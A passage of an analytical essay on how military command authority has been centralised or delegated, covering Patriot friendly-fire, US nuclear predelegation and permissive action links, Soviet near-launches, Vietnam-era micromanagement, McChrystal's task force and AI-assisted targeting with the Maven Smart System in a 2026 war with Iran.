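These accidents do not show that people should have controlled every shot. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles. The board counted eight interceptions and a probable ninth, and none of the missiles caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces. Patriot's record looks better or worse depending on how the shootdowns are counted. Hawley counts two friendly-fire incidents in 11 engagements, which matches the nine missiles plus the two aircraft. Ding's figure of three in 12 appears to include the F-16, although no Patriot crew fired at it.

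Official interception figures also deserve some caution. After the 1991 war the army credited Patriot with stopping over 70 per cent of the Scuds it engaged in Saudi Arabia and over 40 per cent in Israel, but two scientists who studied news video argued that the true rate might be close to zero. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) describes the public argument that followed as unprecedented. The 2003 figures are more reliable because other sensors observed eight of the interceptions, although nine slow missiles were not a severe test of the system.

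In February 1991 a Patriot battery failed to engage a Scud, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer had been running so long that a small timing error had grown large enough to spoil its tracking. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they did not hurry to install it because they assumed crews would restart their computers more often.

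Hawley himself supports automatic operation against large salvos of ballistic missiles, where operators who insisted on approving each shot would soon fall behind. More recent fighting supports both sides of the argument. From late 2023, American warships with Aegis shot down dozens of drones and missiles that the Houthi movement fired from Yemen, including ballistic missiles that left crews very little time to react. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg*, part of the same campaign, shot down an American F/A-18, whose two crew members ejected and survived.

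After the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Moving authority back up the chain of command made another friendly-fire accident much less likely, but a ballistic missile might well have arrived before the permission did. Hawley says the order in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more missiles for Patriot to stop, so the order's effect on missile defence was never tested.

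## Nuclear weapons: authority granted in advance and authority locked

Governments with nuclear weapons face the trade-off that the US Air Force faced with Patriot in 2003, with far more at stake. Their forces might fail to use the weapons after a legitimate order, or somebody might use them without one. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, call this the "always-never dilemma" and point out that many safeguards against one error make the other more likely. A bomber crew that can arm its own bombs can retaliate after an enemy has destroyed headquarters, but it can also start a war by itself.

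A president may have to decide how much to delegate before a nuclear war begins, while most commanders can first see how a battle develops. The first missiles might kill the president or cut his communications, and nobody could then send a distant commander the authority to respond. Unless commanders already have that authority, an enemy could disable the whole arsenal by destroying a few headquarters. The legal line of succession does not solve the problem, because the vice president and the Speaker of the House might also be dead or out of contact, and Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful of the officials in line would be ready to manage a nuclear war. Predelegation costs almost nothing compared with communications that could survive any attack, and the president can take back control if contact returns.

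### Truman takes the decision

At first, American presidents controlled the bomb less closely. The Secretary of War and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved the July 1945 order to drop atomic bombs on Japan. President Truman had accepted the plan, but according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), he took no part in issuing it. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Marshall learned from a memo that a third bomb would soon be ready. He wrote on the memo that the bomb was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President".

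In 1948 Truman refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs, because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The bombs had no locks, so anyone who had one could set it off. That September the National Security Council made it formal policy that the president would decide whether to use them. Authority had moved up to the president without any change in communications. Truman could have reached his bomber commanders about as easily in July 1945 as in August, but by August he had seen what the bombs did.

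### Eisenhower's instructions

By the mid-1950s American planners feared a surprise Soviet nuclear attack. In February 1956 President Eisenhower asked his advisers whether a commander who saw enemy bombers approaching on radar would not use every weapon he had. That year Eisenhower authorised air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory, and in 1957 he approved wider guidelines. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), he approved instructions in late 1959 for the heads of the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air Commands.

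Commanders granted authority in advance could act when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president or his successor. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the version of the instructions for the bomber and missile force, required the commander to make sure that he did not assume this authority because of an accident or false information. His authority lasted only until he could reach the president again. Before retaliating for a nuclear attack on the United States, he had to confirm that the attack had happened, using procedures the president had approved.

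President Johnson renewed the instructions in March 1964 in much the same form. That September his national security adviser summarised them for him in a memo (Bundy, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*), which set out four situations:

| Situation | Could the commander act without the president? | What he could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US from air or space | Yes, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
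| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Yes, on the same condition | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the US | Only after every effort to reach the president | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Only after every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

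Bundy explained that Eisenhower had thought the decision much less serious when the weapons would hit only military forces. Eisenhower also worried about how far down the chain of command the authority would go. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that in December 1958 he insisted that senior commanders get his specific approval before passing it to subordinates, such as the general commanding the Seventh Army in Europe. Armed forces can set the same kinds of limits, on targets, conditions and duration, in advance for an autonomous weapon.

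Commanders still had to judge whether the conditions applied. Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command for most of the 1950s, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Nothing in the declassified instructions allowed that. In January 1963 Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense under Kennedy and Johnson, warned colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. In 1964 he nevertheless recommended renewing the instructions.

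### What later presidents did

Bundy warned Kennedy in January 1961 that a subordinate might start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. Kennedy did not change the instructions, and they were in force during the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1964, during an election campaign, Johnson said publicly that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy advised him that this was inaccurate and that he should admit that instructions existed for special emergencies, but Johnson did not correct the statement.

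In October 1968 Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing the instructions, by then code-named "Furtherance". The existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) notes that this applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of who was responsible. Bundy's 1964 summary had not mentioned China, and had allowed a strike on the Soviet Union only after a nuclear attack on the United States. Either he left something out or the orders had changed since, and the declassified papers do not show which. Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, told Johnson, "This was dangerous." The next day Johnson approved new instructions that allowed a limited response against the country responsible and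 required a conventional response to a conventional attack.

Burr partly defends the earlier presidents. He argues that one purpose of predelegation was to prevent a catastrophe by stopping a commander under attack in Europe from striking the Soviet Union on his own authority. But he points out that the American war plan of the time assumed a massive nuclear attack from the start, so the limits might not have held for long. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues more generally that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes unintended escalation more likely, even if neither side crosses a line the other has drawn.

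It is unclear when predelegation ended, or whether it has. Knight-Boyle says that later governments withdrew it in stages. The last formal authority appears to have belonged to the head of North American air defence, who could use low-yield weapons under severe restrictions until 1992. Feaver and Geers wrote in 2017 that the public did not know whether any predelegation remained. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Knight-Boyle adds that better warning and communications helped make the withdrawal possible. Better communications therefore helped return authority to the president, but the president also had to want it back.

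### Putting a lock on the rule

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. The idea gained support after members of a congressional committee toured American bases in Europe in late 1960 with Harold Agnew, a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Agnew saw West German aircraft armed with American nuclear bombs and asked the young American guarding them what he would do if the pilots tried to take off without permission. The guard was not sure, and Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs. This account is Agnew's own recollection, given many years later in a documentary that Burr (2014) reviews in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*.

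Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until his officials had a plan for locks. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) contains his decision and the advice behind it, from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four possible aims:

- to stop a single "psychotic" person from firing a weapon
- to meet the legal and political requirement for American control
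- to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in combat
- to make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it

He thought the available locks would help greatly with the first and deter the third, but could not fully achieve the last. Kennedy chose the widest of Wiesner's five options, which covered weapons for both American and allied forces in NATO. Wiesner expected this option to cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. It included no lock for the Davy Crockett, a very small nuclear weapon for troops near the front.

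A rule against firing without orders works only if the people holding the weapon obey it. With a lock, they also need a number that comes with the order, so disobedience alone is not enough to fire the weapon. Whoever keeps the number has real authority over the weapon. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold it, and that in an emergency the president could release it to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the old arrangement. Locks therefore conflict with predelegation. Feaver and Geers explain that a commander who must act when nobody can reach him needs everything required for a valid launch order, so the lock cannot restrain him.

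The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they cared more about readiness. Strategic Air Command kept the lock from having much effect. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, wrote that until 1977 the unlock code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, which every crew knew. The military told Congress that crews had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair was by then campaigning to abolish nuclear weapons, but his evidence is strong. He quotes a 1973 technical manual's instruction to keep the switches at 00000000 under normal conditions. The command's history for 1977 describes removing the code from the launch centres to end their "independent launch capability".

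According to Blair, the command made the change mainly to save money. It wanted fewer crew members, each on duty more often, so it had to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift. An awake officer with the code might then have been able to launch alone. Missile submarines, which are hard to reach by radio, went without such a control for even longer. Knight-Boyle reports that their crews kept some technical ability to launch without contact until 1997.

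### B-59, October 1962

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small depth charges to signal the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The US Navy did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo (Burr and Blanton, 2002, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*). Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of the signals, but Soviet submarine captains later said they never received it. B-59 was out of contact with Moscow, and its officers did not know whether a war had started. The submarine surfaced that night without firing.

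Accounts of what happened on board rely on memories recorded decades later. The best-known is from Vadim Orlov, an officer on B-59, and appears in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). Orlov said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo and shouted that they would sink the Americans even if they died themselves. In Orlov's account, Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer, and decided to surface. The National Security Archive calls Orlov's description of the torpedo order controversial.

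In a 1997 talk quoted by the History News Network, Arkhipov said that American aircraft flew low over the submarine, fired cannon and turned on searchlights that blinded the men on the bridge, and that Savitsky was in shock. The submarine must already have surfaced for men to be on the bridge, so Arkhipov places the danger later than Orlov does. According to the National Security Archive, his talk also implies that the captain could have used the torpedo.

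In popular accounts, such as The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020), two officers had agreed to fire, and the launch was prevented only because Arkhipov was aboard and therefore had a say. Orlov's published account describes a consultation, not a vote, and says that Savitsky made the decision. Arkhipov may well have calmed Savitsky down. The firmest conclusion is that Moscow had sent out a nuclear weapon with a crew it could not reliably reach, and that the restraint came from the tired men aboard.

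### Petrov, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the satellite warnings.

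Yury Votintsev, the general in charge of Soviet missile defence, confirmed the false alarm in the 1990s. Petrov's reasoning is known mainly from his own interviews. He said that he did not expect a real attack to begin with only five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. He also admitted he was partly guessing.

Petrov had no power to launch anything; his job was to report to superiors, who would have decided what to do. Russian officials have since argued that no one would have ordered a launch on the evidence of one system, and nobody can prove otherwise. But Soviet leaders would have had only minutes, and a confident warning from Petrov would have shaped what they believed. Petrov did not believe a false report from his computers, whereas the *Vincennes* crew believed a false report even though its computers had accurate data.

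### Perimeter and the promises to keep people in control

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand", so that it could retaliate even if an attack destroyed its leadership. The system entered service around 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from interviews with former Soviet officers, especially Valery Yarynich, who worked on it. By their account, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, launch authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles. Soviet designers considered a version without the officers, but Yarynich said the leadership rejected it. Perimeter therefore automated much of the decision to delegate authority,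 but left the decision to launch to people. A Russian general said in 2011 that the system still existed.

Several governments have since promised to keep people in control. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. In December 2024 the US Congress declared it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. An earlier bill to ban spending on any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control did not become law.

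These commitments are legally weak. The Lima statement was not a treaty and included no means of checking compliance, and Biden left office two months after the meeting. The declaration by Congress has no expiry date, so it still applied in 2026, but it sets no penalty. American policy still gives the president sole authority, which the government reaffirmed in its 2024 nuclear guidance. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China or the United States could let software make the judgement Petrov made, about whether a warning was real, without breaking the statement. The 2022 pledge also covers the information behind the decision, but China has not joined it.

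## Live links from headquarters to the front: Vietnam to the drone wars

Since 1948, American policy had reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, except where he had authorized others in advance. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson took similar control over many decisions about conventional bombing in Rolling Thunder, the American campaign against North Vietnam that lasted until 1968. Critics of political interference in war have cited the campaign ever since.

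### Choosing targets in Washington

Much of the popular evidence that Johnson personally controlled the bombing is a boast attributed to him. The introduction to a reprint of *Air War Against North Vietnam*, a 1967 report by the Senate's Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee, quotes him as saying that airmen "can't even bomb an outhouse without my approval". HistoryNet's version has "hit" instead of "bomb" and "permission" instead of "approval". Neither source gives a date or names a witness.

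The US Air Force's official history, *To Hanoi and Back* (Thompson, 2000), supports the boast for some targets. In Thompson's account, Johnson liked to meet the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, and the Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, for lunch on Tuesdays. McNamara brought a list of proposed targets with estimates of civilian casualties. Johnson approved a dozen at most, and any that pilots did not hit within the week needed his approval again. Fighters could not bomb accurately through cloud, which covers much of North Vietnam in March, so an approval could easily expire before the sky cleared. Notes from May 1967, published by the National Security Archive, list no military officers among those who attended these lunches.

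Johnson relaxed the procedure over time. From September 1965 he approved some targets indefinitely, and in 1966 programmes lasting one to four months replaced the weekly lists. By the end of that year he had personally approved more than 200 targets but was still refusing many of the 94 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had first proposed.

But most of the bombing was not aimed at targets on these lists. *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, from October 1966, reports almost 84,000 attack sorties (flights by single aircraft) over North Vietnam, only about a quarter of them against fixed targets. Most were armed reconnaissance, which Berg's *Control, Coordinate, or Deconflict* describes as pilots patrolling a road or railway and attacking the trucks, trains or other permitted targets they found. Johnson decided where they could patrol, and by July 1966 he allowed it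 everywhere in North Vietnam except a strip along the Chinese border and circles around Hanoi and the port of Haiphong. Franz writes that civilian planners in Washington chose weapons loads, approach routes and attack profiles for individual strikes. That may be true of some raids on fixed targets, but it cannot be true of armed reconnaissance, because pilots found those targets in flight.

The armed forces created some of the rigidity themselves. Berg points out that the air force and navy, not the White House, divided North Vietnam into "route packages", zones that each service mostly kept to itself. General William Momyer, who ran the air force's part of the campaign from near Saigon, thought the zones wasted aircraft. He also delegated little, and according to Thompson was virtually his own deputy for operations.

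Johnson kept control mainly because of China, which had entered the Korean War when American troops moved into North Korea. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder* lists some of the resulting rules. Pilots could not attack a missile site unless it had fired at them, and for two years they could not bomb the bases of the fighters attacking them. The Senate subcommittee concluded that such controls had "shackled the true potential of airpower". Thompson, an air force historian, calls the controls self-defeating.

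The airmen had a good case about tactics. By the time Johnson allowed a full attack on oil depots in the summer of 1966, the North Vietnamese had moved their fuel into barrels scattered around the country. The airmen's case was weaker on the risk of a wider war. More than 100,000 Chinese labourers and air defence troops had already come to North Vietnam to repair and protect its railways, and no squadron commander could judge what would bring the rest of the Chinese army into the war.

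Johnson did all this from lists, maps and casualty estimates, without any live view. American ground radar did not reach the Red River delta around Hanoi, and even the control centres in the region could do little to direct aircraft there. Johnson could have followed the same procedure with the telegraph Lincoln used.

### Helicopters over the battle

In South Vietnam, commanders had a live view of the fighting. Lighter radios and plentiful helicopters let a colonel circle above his own companies and talk to them as they fought. In *Command in War* (1985), the historian Martin van Creveld describes a composite scene in which a company commander is in a firefight with his battalion commander overhead, his brigade commander circling higher, and his division commander higher still.

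US Army doctrine at the time held that the senior leader on the ground had the best perspective. Franz argues that helicopters gave airborne commanders the illusion that they knew perfectly what was happening below. A colonel at 1,500 feet could see a river or a clearing that the captain could not, and could direct artillery or call a helicopter for the wounded. But he could not see under the trees, where the enemy usually was, and the captain had to stop and answer his questions. The critics Franz cites say that junior officers lost trust in their seniors and became reluctant to act without orders. His student paper relies on these later critics, so it is better evidence of how officers remembered the war than of how often colonels took over.

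### The Mayaguez, May 1975

On 12 May 1975, Cambodia's Khmer Rouge government seized an American container ship, the *Mayaguez*. Three days later, US Marines boarded the ship and landed on the island of Koh Tang, where officials believed the crew was being held. The crew was in neither place, and the Cambodians released them just as the operation began. Forty-one American servicemen died.

Singer uses the episode as an example of meddling. He repeats an account from a 1997 book, in which the commander on the scene received so much advice from Washington that he "just turned the radios off". *Abandon Ship* (Hughes, 2016) opens with another writer's judgment that the president's office micromanaged the fight on the island.

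Christopher Lamb of the National Defense University examined declassified messages and interviewed participants for a book published by the Joint Chiefs' history office. The Department of War's *Lessons Learned From 1975 Mayaguez Incident* summarises his findings. Lamb agrees that the White House ran the crisis, and calls it the only one a president managed directly through the National Security Council alone. But the Pentagon did not do everything President Ford wanted. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and his officials refused to order attacks on every patrol boat, because the crew might be aboard one. They also cut back air strikes on the mainland so that carrier aircraft could help the marines. Ford dismissed Schlesinger for what he saw as insubordination, but Lamb concludes that Schlesinger had saved the crew's lives.

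On Koh Tang, the problem was too little supervision. American intelligence estimated that 100 to 200 Cambodians held the island, but nobody properly shared the estimate with the marines. About 100 of the 270 marines went to the ship, which left too few for the island. Senior commanders wrongly assumed that their subordinates had arranged air support, and the subordinates wrongly assumed that they had the same intelligence as their superiors. A few questions from either side would have exposed the mistake. Officials in Washington had a fast link to the region, but they used it to argue about boats while the marines landed without the estimate.

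Even when a president delegates, the commanders below him may not. Franz praises Ronald Reagan for leaving the targets and timing of a 1983 air strike in Lebanon entirely to the military. But a higher military headquarters moved the launch forward by several hours, and the carriers' crews took off in a hurry, some with only part of their planned bomb load. Syrian gunners shot down two of the aircraft.

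### What the network was supposed to do

In 1969 General William Westmoreland, who had commanded American forces in Vietnam until 1968, predicted that sensors, computers and automatic communications would keep commanders continually aware of "the entire battlefield panorama". This hope began with SAGE, and Reynolds traces it through half a century of later American programmes.

The Pentagon's research agency started the Strategic Computing Initiative in the early 1980s and spent about a billion dollars on it over a decade. One of its projects was a battle management system for the navy, in which "expert systems", programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, would help commanders assess a situation and choose a response. Both the technology and the funding fell short. In the late 1990s the US Army began Future Combat Systems, a plan to connect new vehicles, robots and sensors on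 a single wireless network so that its soldiers could "see first, understand first, act first". The army cancelled the programme in 2009. A 2012 RAND review attributed the failure partly to rushed timetables and changing goals. It also found that the software had trouble automatically merging reports into one shared picture, which the rest of the plan depended on.

Joint All-Domain Command and Control, whose strategy the Pentagon published in 2022, is meant to link sensors and decision-makers across all the armed services. Its slogan is "sense, make sense, act". Reynolds sees in it the same ambition as in the two earlier programmes, although he concedes that the early work was mostly on shared data and cloud computing, which are more modest aims. Some of his doubts about AI, which date from 2022, have not held up well. His history is still a useful warning about timetables, but two disappointing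 programmes cannot show that a third will fail when the computers are so much better.

Westmoreland expected the network to help the commander, but the theorists of network-centric warfare in the 1990s expected it to help everyone else. *Network Centric Warfare, Command, and the Nature of War* (Smith, 2010) sets out their reasoning. A network lets units share information, which gives them a common picture of the battle. They can then coordinate directly with each other, or "self-synchronize", and so act faster than an enemy who waits for orders.

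For example, suppose one company is stuck at a bridge. Under the old system, it would report to battalion headquarters, which would decide whether to send help and then order a second company to move. On the network, the second company sees the problem on its screen and goes to help without waiting for an order. David Alberts and Richard Hayes took the idea furthest in *Power to the Edge* (2003), arguing that command and control "does not require a single commander".

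Smith, an Australian lieutenant colonel, objects that the theorists reduce command to making decisions and controlling people, and leave out leadership and authority. In the bridge example, a third company might also see the trouble and move, leaving a gap in the line. Both companies can see on the screen where everyone is, but somebody still has to decide which of them is needed more elsewhere, and answer for it if the choice is wrong. Smith draws his own idea of command from Frederick the Great, Napoleon and Eisenhower, examples likely to favour the single commander. The theorists had also assumed that once junior officers could see the picture, senior officers would leave them to use it.

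### What the generals could see

In March 2002, American and Afghan troops attacked Taliban and al-Qaeda fighters in the Shah-i-Khot valley in Afghanistan, in Operation Anaconda. A Predator drone sent live video of the battle to headquarters as far away as the United States. Major Louis Bello, who coordinated fire support for the American division there, told a reporter that the video tended to "seduce" commanders. They concentrated on whatever the drone was filming, though something more important was often happening elsewhere. American commanders watching the video also mistook al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain for Americans, because the plan had put Americans there.

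Good video at headquarters also didn't help when nobody could reach the troops. On 4 March a Navy SEAL fell from a helicopter on a peak called Takur Ghar. His team went back for him, met heavy fire and withdrew down the slope. Army Rangers who were already flying to help landed on the peak without knowing that the SEALs had left it. According to the Pentagon's own summary of the battle, this happened because communications with the helicopter were intermittent. Seven Americans died on the mountain, and part of the fight was in view of a drone.

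A similar mistake happened a year later in the invasion of Iraq, with a map instead of a video. Blue Force Tracker showed American units as blue symbols on a screen. Beacons on their vehicles reported their positions automatically by satellite, but an enemy symbol appeared only if somebody had found the enemy and entered a report. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, saw several units of the army's V Corps with no Iraqis marked near them, concluded that they were neither moving nor fighting, and berated his land commander. Those units were in one of the hardest battles of the invasion, against irregular fighters called the Saddam Fedayeen, who moved in groups too small to have symbols on Franks's map. Singer takes the story from *Cobra II*, a history by a journalist and a retired general.

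Junior officers had the same gap in their information. In April 2003 Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's battalion seized a bridge over the Euphrates south-west of Baghdad. He later said he had almost no intelligence about its defenders or the large Iraqi force that attacked him there that night. The tracker still helped units like his find one another in the dark and in sandstorms, and *On Point*, the army's early history of the invasion, praises it for that. But units also need information about the enemy to self-synchronize, and the network mostly showed them friendly forces.

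### Too many people watching

Live video also gave more people a reason to intervene. During Anaconda, Major General Franklin Hagenbeck commanded the American ground forces, but officers from Tampa to the Pentagon were watching the same pictures. Hagenbeck said they felt "in a position to get involved in the battle". Staff at higher headquarters phoned his staff with suggestions, and some wanted details for their own generals' morning briefings.

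None of these callers had gained formal authority, but an officer in Florida could now have an opinion about a particular ridge, and junior officers find it hard to ignore a suggestion from a senior headquarters. Singer describes a Marine officer in Afghanistan who received orders from three senior commanders. One told him to seize a town 50 miles away, another to seize only the road outside it, and the third to go no further than five miles from his base. He chose to seize the town. Drone crews had a related problem, because their aircraft took off from a base in the Persian Gulf and flew over Iraq under the control of operators in Nevada. One squadron officer said that commanders in each place thought they were in charge of him.

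The most direct interference came from generals who took over a subordinate's work. A former special operations captain told Singer that during a search for an escaped insurgent, a brigadier general four levels of command above him watched drone video in Baghdad and radioed him to say where to put individual soldiers. Singer thinks this kind of work attracts generals because many of them remember their years in the field as the best of their careers. Meanwhile, their own work is delayed. One air force officer said he had information that could have saved lives, but it "sat in someone's e-mail queue for six hours". Another worried that a lieutenant who learns to leave the thinking to headquarters may become a general without ever having made the decisions himself.

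Singer's interviews and anecdotes refute the claim that a network will decentralize command by itself, though they do not show how common such interference was.

### McChrystal's command in Iraq

General Stanley McChrystal had more live video than almost anyone Singer interviewed, and said he used it to delegate more. From 2003 to 2008 he led the Joint Special Operations Command, whose task force in Iraq hunted the leaders of al-Qaeda in Iraq. He gives his own account in his memoir and in *Team of Teams* (2015), which he wrote with three co-authors.

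When he took over, the task force's units were excellent but shared little information. A raiding team might capture a man along with his phone and papers, then send the material in a sack to a headquarters where it could lie unopened. Analysts in the intelligence agencies kept what they knew to themselves. By the time anyone worked out where the captured man's associates lived, they had usually moved.

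McChrystal started by sharing information more widely. He brought analysts from the various agencies into one large room at Balad, north of Baghdad, with screens that everybody could see. He sent some of his best people to other organisations as liaison officers, reasoning that if a unit didn't hate to lose someone, it had picked the wrong person. Six days a week he held a video conference of up to two hours, which about 7,000 people in many countries could eventually join. A junior analyst would brief for a minute or so, and then McChrystal and others would question her in front of everyone. People who listened every day learned what other units were doing and how their commander thought.

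McChrystal then changed who made the decisions. Subordinates used to wake him at night to approve air strikes, but he found he seldom knew anything they did not, so his approval added delay and very little judgment. He explained to the whole command how he thought about such decisions and told subordinates to make them, while he remained responsible. His rule of thumb was that they could do anything that helped the mission, as long as it was not illegal or immoral. He called this approach "eyes on, hands off". He had expected to trade some quality for speed, but reported that the decisions also got better because people closer to the problem were making them.

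McChrystal and the general with the Predator in Singer's article both knew they would have to answer for a mistake. The general concluded that he should therefore make the decision himself, while McChrystal concluded that he should make sure the people deciding knew what he knew.

By his account, the task force carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and 300 a month two years later, with only a small increase in people and money. Earlier, one raid might lead to another days later. By 2006 a team could photograph documents on the spot and send them to Balad, and another team could have an address to raid before morning.

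Headquarters still decided which units got the scarce surveillance drones, and that choice affected every raid. Much like RAF Fighter Command in 1940, it allocated resources centrally, shared information, and left the fighting to the people on the spot. The daily conference also took up thousands of hours of senior people's time, which McChrystal defended as necessary for letting them decide alone afterwards.

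The raid figures come from the man whose reforms they support, and they measure the number of raids rather than their results. The task force also had many more surveillance aircraft by 2006, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from delegation. In *Top Secret America* (2011), the journalists Dana Priest and William Arkin reported that, according to two senior commanders, the command's raids found the right home, business or person only about half the time, which the commanders considered a good rate. More frequent raids therefore also made it more likely that soldiers would break into the home of an Iraqi family they weren't looking for.

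The effect on the war is also disputed. In June 2006 the task force tracked down and killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, but violence kept rising for months before falling sharply during 2007. McChrystal's admirers give the raids much of the credit for the decline. The political scientists Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro argued in 2012 that the main cause was the combination of extra American troops and Sunni tribes that had turned against al-Qaeda.

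The most serious criticism is about oversight. At Camp Nama, the task force's detention site near Baghdad airport, interrogators beat and abused prisoners, and by 2006 the military had disciplined 34 members of the task force for mistreating detainees. Some of the abuse happened after McChrystal had taken command. He later acknowledged failures but denied that the abuse was ever policy. Secrecy kept outsiders away from the camp, and a commander who watches raids on video every night may not see how the prisoners are treated afterwards.

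An ordinary army would also find it hard to copy McChrystal. His units were small, carefully selected and very experienced, and they repeated one kind of operation night after night. Their enemy could not jam their video or use radio emissions to find and destroy their headquarters.

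## The Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran

By 2006, McChrystal's task force in Iraq was carrying out about 300 raids a month. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, planned the strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and recommends targets. Maven's recommended targets included a primary school in the southern town of Minab.

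### How Maven turns data into a strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. Palantir has since built it into a system that covers most of the work between finding a target and attacking it. As Klare describes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), the system collects satellite and drone imagery, radar signals, electronic communications and other data, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield.

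An officer who wants to attack Iran's coastal radar stations can ask Maven for a list of them, ranked by importance. For each one, the system shows which American unit is best placed to attack and suggests a route and a weapon. The officer picks a target and a plan by clicking on the screen, and other officers are supposed to review the target before anyone orders the strike. After the strike, the system can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

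Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that commanders used to consult "eight or nine systems" to do this. That was slow, but each time staff moved a target from one system to the next, somebody had another chance to look at it.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, was added to Maven in late 2024. (The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic in a dispute over limits on the model's use.) Accounts of what Claude did differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says it scanned and summarised documents for Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that it did not directly create targets but helped intelligence officers identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts may differ less than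 they seem to, because a model that summarises the documents behind a target list also influences the list. It is not publicly known whether Claude ever processed the entry for the Minab school.

People still did much of the work. Analysts had spent decades compiling lists of fixed sites, such as bases, and military lawyers examined them. Albergotti's sources said reviewers would normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A commander then decided whether to attack. Maven was a decision-support system and did not change who held formal authority.

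The number of targets changed far more than the rules did. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, including about 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. In 1965 President Johnson approved at most a dozen listed targets a week. At that rate, he would have needed more than a year and a half to approve the first day's targets in Iran.

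The Decoder reports that the software suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and Torpey (2026), *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reports that US forces hit more than 1,000. If both figures are right, people may have rejected very few suggestions. But journalists may instead have described the same number in two ways.

### The school at Minab

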